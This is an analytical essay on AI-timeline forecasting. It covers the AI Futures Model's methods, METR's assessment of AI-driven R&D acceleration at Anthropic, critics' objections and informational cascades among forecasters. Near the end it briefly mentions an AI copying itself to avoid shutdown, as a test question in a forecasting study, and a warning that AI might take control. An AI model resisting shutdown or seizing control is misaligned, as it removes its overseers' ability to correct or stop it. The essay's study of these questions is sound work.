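In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model it had published with *AI 2027*. The new AI Futures Model simulates how effective compute grows at the leading AI company, including AI's contribution to AI research, and estimates when there will be enough for an Automated Coder (AC) and later milestones. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. The AI Futures Project attributed most of that shift to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, so the change came mostly from the modeling and not from news about AI.

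The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. At first the group derived this from METR's time horizons, although nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate it, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave close dates. This surprised the group, which took it as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

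### How coding uplift becomes a date

The group gives coding uplift the most weight, because it finds it easier to say how much an AC would speed up coding than what time horizon or revenue would go with one. The simplest version of the method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. If uplift today is $u_0$, uplift at AC is $u_{AC}$ and the excess doubles every $d$ months, the wait $t$ in months satisfies

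$$(u_0-1)\,2^{t/d} = u_{AC}-1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo thought that AI currently made engineers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an AC would make them 20 times as fast. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

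| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

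The alternatives are all plausible, since *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions them all. A METR study had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April had estimated their own uplift at about 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole. Kokotajlo chose 2. With everything else fixed, estimates from 1.04 to 4 give dates up to 31 months apart.

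Unlike the accelerating curve in the 2025 model, this method responds to evidence. Halving today's excess always delays the forecast date by one doubling time. But the evidence about today's uplift is so poor that the forecaster has to choose a value from a wide range, and that choice can move the date by more than two years.

The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Reported uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The second figure described Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gave about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo replied to the worry about self-reports by saying that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate, which is right if employees always inflate the excess by the same factor. If they triple it, for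 example, the true figures are 1.08 and 2, and the number of doublings is unchanged.

But the first figure was a median among employees selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. A change in who answered, or in how enthusiastic they were, would look like growth.

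### What the methods share

Kokotajlo called the agreement independent because he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", but said they had done their best not to look at results while choosing inputs. The one exception it noted was Eli Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

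That precaution makes deliberate tuning unlikely, and the exception doesn't concern Kokotajlo's numbers. It guards less well against expectations a forecaster already has. Kokotajlo had been using the time-horizon method since December, so he knew roughly what date it gave. The uplift calculation is also simple enough that a person can roughly guess the result without doing it. His overall median in April had been mid-2028, and in August the simple uplift model gave May 2028. The two dates may be close because both reflect the same facts, but a forecaster who found mid-2028 plausible would also tend to find inputs that lead there plausible.

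The larger model connects the methods in a second way. Three settings control how it combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labor. Today's uplift determines the first setting in all three methods. The second describes how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the third is the level of capability at which AI can do all of them. The time-horizon and revenue methods each supply the third setting directly, while the uplift method supplies the current doubling time, which the model uses to infer the third setting. All three methods then use the same simulation of future progress to turn the required capability into a date.

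Some errors in that simulation cancel. The forecasters enter each trend in calendar time, such as a doubling every five months. The model uses today's rate of progress to convert the trend into a required capability, then uses the same rate to calculate when AI will reach it. An error in today's rate therefore mostly cancels, but an error in how the rate will change does not. Suppose each method requires two more years of progress at today's pace, and AI assistance makes the average pace 1.5 times as fast. All three dates should then be 16 months away instead of 24. A forecaster who missed that acceleration would get three dates that agreed but were each eight months too late.

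The revenue method adds different data but also requires more judgment. It treats revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The group used five- to sevenfold growth instead, because it expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the rates it could choose from. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and their combined growth had risen from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue takes 12 months to rise tenfold at Anthropic's rate, 14 to 17 at the group's and about 22 at 3.5-fold growth.

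Even the measurements may share a weakness. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. If those models gave AI a one-time boost, forecasts that extrapolate the recent pace of either metric will be too early for the same reason.

The forecasters also influenced one another. Kokotajlo would have used a doubling time shorter than five months based on his own reading of the evidence, but he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. In the simple model, using five months instead of 3.5 makes the date six months later. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, both used the same unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research to help set inputs. The evaluation measured "research taste", the ability to choose promising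 experiments and judge their results.

Kokotajlo noticed further agreement when he compared events with *AI 2027*. By August, they seemed to be moving at about 75% of the story's speed, which implied an AC in mid-2027, while 60% would have implied early 2028. He moved his median one month earlier because of this. The comparison can show whether events have kept to the story's schedule, but the date it gives still depends on what he believed when he wrote the story.

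The quantities behind the 75% also differ widely. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put the overall speed at about 65%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level by the group's own estimate, while revenue was at 80%. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Uplift and revenue are two of the quantities that agreed in August, after the group had chosen new inputs for them.

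### Three forecasters and one model

Changing the forecaster moved the August dates much more than changing the method did. These are the final forecasts for an AC, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
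| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span 26 months, but the forecasters chose them after seeing the model's output, and they adjusted it differently. Kokotajlo set his median earlier than the model's, but within a month of it. Halstead thought the model too confident and cut its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Since Kokotajlo moved earlier and the other two moved later, the model's outputs for the three must have been closer together than the medians in the table.

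Lifland had good reason to forecast a later date than his model gave. He had done the same in 2025, and he now thought that later date looked more accurate than the model's. He adjusted less this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

The spread between forecasters is still the better guide to how uncertain the date is. These three people used the same model, discussed the same evidence and partly deferred to one another, yet their medians still differed by two years. A team that started from scratch would probably have differed by more. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods mainly shows that his beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent. That is useful to know, but it is little evidence about whether an AC will arrive in 2027 or 2030.

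### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence suggesting that the shared part of the model was wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

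METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

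Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said that gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

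Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers.

Two estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, 1.9 and 1.97, are not separate confirmations, because both came from the company's internal data. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that document that one of Anthropic's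 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The AI Futures Project took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This figure follows if shares of an acceleration multiply, because 80 percent of a doubling is then $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.31 with the all-developer figure of 1.4, and 2.4 with METR's informal upper value of 3.

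In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model was the most aggressive of the three versions, and it gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. He could not have found a flaw in the model's simulation of how AI speeds up research by comparing his three methods, because all of them used that simulation. Their agreement made him slightly more confident just before the simulation failed a test, if METR's estimate is right.

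The result may be wrong, and it is surprising enough to cast some doubt on the measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report such an acceleration 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the 4% estimate would raise it only to 20%. The group moved much further, so it must also have lost trust in its August model. That was reasonable, since few people would have bet at 25 to 1 on an untested model of AI research.

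### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published an update focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a later milestone than the AC. Every forecaster in the group now thought an SAR would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly because of the urgency and that the modeling might contain errors.

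They used several simple extrapolations, a small model by Tom Davidson, and their own model after discarding the runs that did not fit METR's findings.

| Method | Date for an SAR | Where its main input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress, put through a simplified AI Futures Model |
| Extend the growth in labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates of their own speedup |
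| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph that Anthropic published |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | December 2027 | Capability scores and staff estimates |
| The same, assuming no useful automation a year earlier | July 2027 | Capability scores and METR's acceleration |
| Davidson's model | During 2027 | An assumption that AI can keep improving itself through software alone |
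| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | The August model and METR's estimate |

The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, so they are not suspiciously close. But nearly every method relies on what happened at one company over about a year, as reported by that company's staff, its published graph or METR's partly redacted study. If the errors of all seven methods correlate at 0.8, which is only a guess, together they provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent methods.

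METR's researchers also have some ties to this group of forecasters. Nikola Jurkovic, who supplied one set of inputs for the *AI 2027* model, contributed to a later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). This is another way expectations can spread between the two groups, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is the most useful of the seven because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, not that AI caused the acceleration or will cause more. It still depends on how much research taste AI has now and how much an SAR needs, both of which are hard to measure. The labor method gives the latest date. The group thought this date could be too early, because staff may exaggerate their speedup, or too late, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially.

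The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. Its filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the August model, and those runs combine unusual values of many inputs. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that. The group looked for the reason its August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the surviving runs may fit the observations for the wrong reasons.

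In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same evidence and put the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes both how much of the acceleration AI caused and how much one can infer about superintelligence from that acceleration.

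The first objection concerns computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but not in the compute for experiments. Tadepalli thought it very likely that experimental compute had grown faster than usual, because a company should give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. A model by Greenblatt implies that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI's help stayed the same. Tadepalli concluded that experimental compute was probably about as important as AI uplift.

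That depends on how large the acceleration was. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 makes up 31% of a twofold acceleration but 64% of a 1.4-fold one. It would make METR's 80% too high in either case, but with a twofold acceleration AI could still account for most of it. The distinction matters for forecasting because money and chips limit how long experimental compute can grow above its trend. If AI's help caused the acceleration, it could instead strengthen as AI improves. (The two are also hard to separate, since on Tadepalli's own argument the company adds compute because AI has made its researchers more productive.)

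Tadepalli also objects that the speedups staff reported are too high to believe. METR had described informal polls in which Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October, the reported speedup had reached 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli and Ajeya Cotra had both used them in their explainers to show that AI alone could have produced the acceleration. In Tadepalli's calculation, making each researcher seven times as fast was enough to speed up overall progress about 1.6-fold.

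Tadepalli then worked out that if the speedup were sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up its best AI. The 98% figure fits a rule in which one researcher working $k$ times as fast is worth $k^2$ researchers working in parallel, because parallel researchers get in each other's way. Under that rule, a sevenfold speedup is worth 49 times the staff, so the company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and be no worse off than if it gave up the AI. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

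OpenAI had asked its researchers nearly the same question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep the best current AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same rule, a team willing to give up 40% of its people has sped up by a factor of $\sqrt{1/0.6}$, or about 1.3. For that speedup, Greenblatt's model gives an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be slightly larger.

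The trade-off question is better than the emoji polls because it makes people think about what they would lose. It also avoids a problem with ratios, which Tadepalli illustrated by doubting that anyone who reports being 12 times as productive would say "1,100% more productive". But the answers are still self-reports, from a different company, and the 1.3 covers only the gain from about a year of better AI, leaving out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

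Together, Tadepalli's two factors explain an acceleration of about 1.4 times (1.24 × 1.12). That equals METR's estimate for all developers but is well below its estimate for Anthropic. So the objections succeed if the all-developer estimate is closer to the truth. If Anthropic did double its pace, something else must explain the rest, and a larger effect of AI is the obvious candidate.

By November, Google DeepMind's public models had nearly caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Six months earlier they had been far behind, and most observers assumed that the company's internal models were too. Tadepalli argued that this would be hard to explain if the quality of a developer's internal AI largely determined how fast the developer improved. The argument is suggestive but indirect, because DeepMind could have caught up by spending more, and Tadepalli acknowledged that its internal models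 might still be behind.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published before Tadepalli's essay, partly answers it. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages: better AI adds research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress has become faster, so at least one stage must be stronger than people thought. Someone who doubts that AI added much labor should conclude that the same effort now produces more progress. This answers Tadepalli's point about labor but not the one about experimental compute, because a temporary increase in compute raises the effort without strengthening any stage. In a revision six days after publication, Davidson made the conclusion about shorter timelines depend on taking METR's report at face value.

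### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's remaining objection is about what happens after an SAR. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this because they think AI will need data from medicine, law, management and other fields, which a faster AI researcher cannot simply generate. METR studied AI research inside one company, so its results give people who expected AI to stall between the two milestones little reason to change their minds.

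Davidson reached a similar conclusion about whether AI progress will accelerate itself once research is automated. He thought the evidence for earlier automation was strong, but the evidence for an explosion in AI progress was only moderate. A roughly twofold speedup without a compute shortage is evidence against shortages appearing immediately, but he had always found it more plausible that they would appear later. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in larger training runs, which would slow progress if the compute supply stopped growing.

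A variant of the AI Futures Model suggests how much this could matter. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) divided research taste into two skills. The first is judging which small experiments will work at full scale, which AI can practice because the results are measurable. The second is judging whether a measured improvement is worth anything in the real world, which is much harder to check. In the variant, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the original model's rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. Changing this one assumption moved the date by 20 months, and no measurement supports either rate.

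The group is less confident about TED-AI before 2028 than about an SAR, which reflects some of this uncertainty. Tadepalli's summary that the group "predict superintelligence in 2027" is therefore too strong, at least for the members whose estimates were nearer 35%.

### Kokotajlo's return to 2027

Kokotajlo's median has moved both earlier and later since he began work on *AI 2027*. The first two entries come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where "intelligence explosion" means the rapid acceleration expected once AI takes over AI research.

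| Time of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only some rows are directly comparable. His median for an AC moved about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, and his median for an SAR then moved about a year earlier in less than three months. These changes count against the simplest kinds of fixed-answer bias, because a forecaster who always gave the same date, or always said the same number of years away, could not have made them.

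These revisions count for less than their size suggests, because some of them did not come from evidence about AI. The later date in December 2025 came largely from rebuilding the model. The April revision combined measurement with judgment. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements. But he also cut the horizon required for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because a measurement showed that one year was enough. That cut removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

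Random noise would also move a forecast in both directions. A forecaster gives better evidence of open-mindedness by saying in advance which observations would change the forecast, and in one respect the group had done this. Its August model assigned probabilities to how much AI would be speeding up progress in November. METR then estimated that speedup, and the group changed its dates when the estimate fell in the model's far tail. A method with a fixed answer would not have been open to such a test. The test also showed that the August dates, on which three methods had agreed, came from a model the group no longer believed three months later.

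The return to 2027 does not confirm the original forecast. In November 2026 the group relied mainly on METR's work at Anthropic, not on the arguments behind the 2024 date. But the forecasters were mostly the same people and already knew the earlier date, and nothing they forecast for 2027 had happened yet.

The path so far has not matched the scenario very well either. In February the group judged uplift to be further behind *AI 2027* than almost anything else it tracked. In November it calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These are not quite the same quantity, but both describe how much AI helps with AI research. A change from far behind to clearly ahead in nine months means either that AI's contribution jumped or that the estimates are very unreliable. If an SAR arrives in 2027, the scenario will have had the right year, although its authors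 spent most of the intervening time expecting an SAR later.

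## How forecasters influence one another

Forecasters with separate models can still make the same mistake if they read the same reports and discuss drafts with each other. The day after METR published its study of Anthropic, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. Greenblatt helped with her modeling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own forecasts with the AI Futures Project. These exchanges probably improved both pieces, but they also mean that readers can't treat the two as independent opinions.

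### How a cascade starts

People can share errors even if each of them reasons well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. A cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to copy the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

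Suppose forecasters announce in turn whether a milestone will arrive before or after 2035. Both answers start out equally likely, and each forecaster has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

The first forecaster follows the evidence and announces "before". If the second forecaster's evidence also points to "before", the second forecaster announces "before" too. If it points to "after", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second forecaster tosses a coin.

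Now suppose the third forecaster's evidence points to "after". It cancels the first forecaster's evidence, so only the second announcement is left to consider. If the milestone really will arrive before 2035, the second forecaster had an 85% chance of announcing "before" (70% from the evidence and half of the other 30% from the coin). If it won't, the chance was 65% (30% plus half of 70%). The third forecaster's probability for "before" is therefore

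$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.65} = 0.57.$$

The third forecaster announces "before", although they would have given it only a 30% chance on their private evidence alone. The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have announced "before" with either kind of private evidence. The fourth and all later forecasters are therefore in the same position as the third.

If each person's evidence is right with probability $p$, the chance that a cascade eventually settles on the right answer is

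$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

| How the group decides, with evidence that is right 70% of the time | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% |
| A cascade of any length | 75% |
| A majority of 11 people, each using only their own evidence | 92% |
| A majority of 101 such people | Over 99.9% |

A hundred people in a cascade are barely more reliable than one person, even though their combined evidence would be enough to make them almost certain. Cascades also start quickly, and in this example the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 0.04%. An observer who mistook ten identical announcements for independent ones would be 99.98% sure of the answer, but should be only 75% sure.

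Cascades are fragile for the same reason. A newcomer whose evidence is right more than 75% of the time should trust it over any number of predecessors. A modest piece of public evidence can reverse the whole group, so a sudden change of opinion among many people doesn't show that the new evidence was strong. In a comparison by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a group whose members can see each other's evidence can recover from a bad start, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating even while people ignore it.

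AI forecasters are somewhere between the two cases. They usually give probabilities, and many explain their reasons. If the third forecaster reported 57% instead of "before", others could work out that that forecaster's private evidence pointed to "after", since evidence for "before" would have given 88%. But they would need to know how much of the 57% came from the earlier announcements, which a median date alone doesn't show.

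People may also copy others to protect their reputations. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers imitate an earlier manager to look competent. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some people who study AI risk feel this pressure too. One recalled feeling uneasy, when answering a 2020 survey, about giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but gave the 65% anyway.

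Online forums can make their members' views look more varied than they are. Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, complains that people on LessWrong stay quiet unless they have something new to add, so posts there vary far more than the beliefs of the best-informed members. If so, the range of opinion on a forum is a poor measure of how independently its members think.

### Whom people defer to

Clarke (2022) suspected that most people who reported a date had not worked it out themselves. They might all be treating each other's dates as independent when nearly everything they knew came from about ten people. Clarke's post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, advertised a survey to find out who those people were.

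In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on AI risk.) The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third produced much the same order.

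The survey's organizers counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Biological Anchors report as one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions. Anyone who adopted Cotra's date also adopted an estimate of algorithmic progress that turned out to be much too low.

The survey was small, its respondents were volunteers, and it predates ChatGPT. It probably also understates deference, both because people like to think they have their own view and because some of the less famous people on the list presumably deferred to the famous ones.

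In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer described tracing one such belief to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. A couple of those people were likewise relying on others they knew, and had also heard it from Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered what the milestone was, but recalled that AI reached it about a year later. If the memory is accurate, the forecast was right, but the dozen opinions amounted to only about one independent opinion.

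Selection into the field can make forecasters agree even if they don't defer to one another. People who expect powerful AI in the next decade have more reason to spend their careers on its dangers than people who expect it in the next century. Another commenter on Clarke's post compared this with philosophy, where 70% of specialists in religion accept or lean toward theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 2033 for AGI. A few months later, the experts on the LEAP panel, whose members include economists and policy researchers, gave a median of 2050. The two surveys may have defined AGI differently, but selection could explain much of the gap. Even if it does, either group could be right, because people who study a subject also learn things about it.

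Shared employers further reduce the number of independent sources. Cotra, Karnofsky, Davidson and Carlsmith, whose work supplied many of the inputs to other people's forecasts, all worked at Open Philanthropy.

People can also reject a view because of who holds it, which Geoffrey Miller called "anti-deference" in the same discussion. If AI safety researchers dismiss a critic such as Gary Marcus, they may become more confident of an early date just because he doubts it. His opinion then affects their forecast as much as a friend's would, but in the opposite direction.

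### Reporting two dates

The usual advice is to keep independent impressions separate from all-things-considered beliefs. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what someone would believe about a question without adjusting for what other people believe. It can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold their views. An all-things-considered belief can include that fact, and probably should. Aird recommends keeping track of both and feeling free to report the independent impression.

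Suppose three forecasters would independently forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050, but each hears the earlier reports before speaking. The first reports 2030. The second averages 2040 with the first report and reports 2035. The third averages 2050 with both earlier reports and reports 2038.

| | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
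| Reported date | 2030 | 2035 | 2038 | 2034 |
| Share of the influence on the average report | 67% | 22% | 11% | |

The three forecasters' reports span eight years, although their independent impressions span twenty. The average of the reports is about six years too early as a summary of what the group knew. The first forecaster has six times as much influence as the third, only because they spoke first. If all three had reported their independent impressions, anyone could have averaged them without counting the first one repeatedly.

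Deferring may well make the third forecaster more accurate, at 2038 rather than 2050, and someone who has to act on one date should use the all-things-considered one. But it causes problems when others combine such dates as if they were independent evidence. Clarke suggests saying where a date comes from, for example that the speaker spent half an hour with the Biological Anchors framework and hasn't checked all its assumptions. Kokotajlo did something similar in August 2026, when he disclosed that he had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

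The advice is hard to follow. One commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that people may think technical arguments persuaded them when they actually trusted the person making the arguments. Clarke admitted making this mistake often. The arguments people hear are also one-sided, because they seldom hear the counterarguments from the same source. Forecasters may also base their independent impressions on the same evidence, so reporting those impressions prevents double counting of opinions but not of data.

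### What eight weeks of argument changed

If reasons spread between forecasters as easily as dates do, forecasters who start far apart should move closer together after a thorough discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Although the question was about risk, much of the disagreement turned out to be about timing.

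*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a group of eleven skeptics and a group of eleven concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

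| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates hardly changed, and not all of the change came from discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

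Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement, although a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their forecasts of when it would replace humans as the main force in the world differed by four centuries, so their agreement about the first milestone was almost no guide to whether they agreed about the second.

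The discussions clarified what the groups disagreed about. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One of the questions whose answer would most reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would still, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

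Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because people with good judgment who change their minds have probably learned something important. Following such peers is reasonable for each person, but it is also how a cascade works. These participants hardly responded to their opponents' arguments, yet they expected to respond if their peers changed their minds. A community like that can disagree with its critics for years and then suddenly change its view.

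The result was not unusual for this kind of exercise. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that somebody's beliefs changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but they often gained a better idea of when each theory holds.

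### The shift of November 2026

Many forecasters shifted their views at the same time after METR published its assessment on 5 November. The AI Futures Project, Davidson and Cotra published within a week. Christiano gave three days of talks and, by Mowshowitz's account, warned that AI might take control within six to twelve months. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job held them back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he explained why he now expected superintelligence by 2030.

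Because of Anthropic's redactions, these forecasters could read METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. This put them in much the same position as the later forecasters in the cascade model. METR's conclusion deserves far more weight than one piece of 70% evidence, because its staff spent weeks inside the company. But no matter how many people change their forecasts because of it, they add little to what METR found unless they also have their own evidence.

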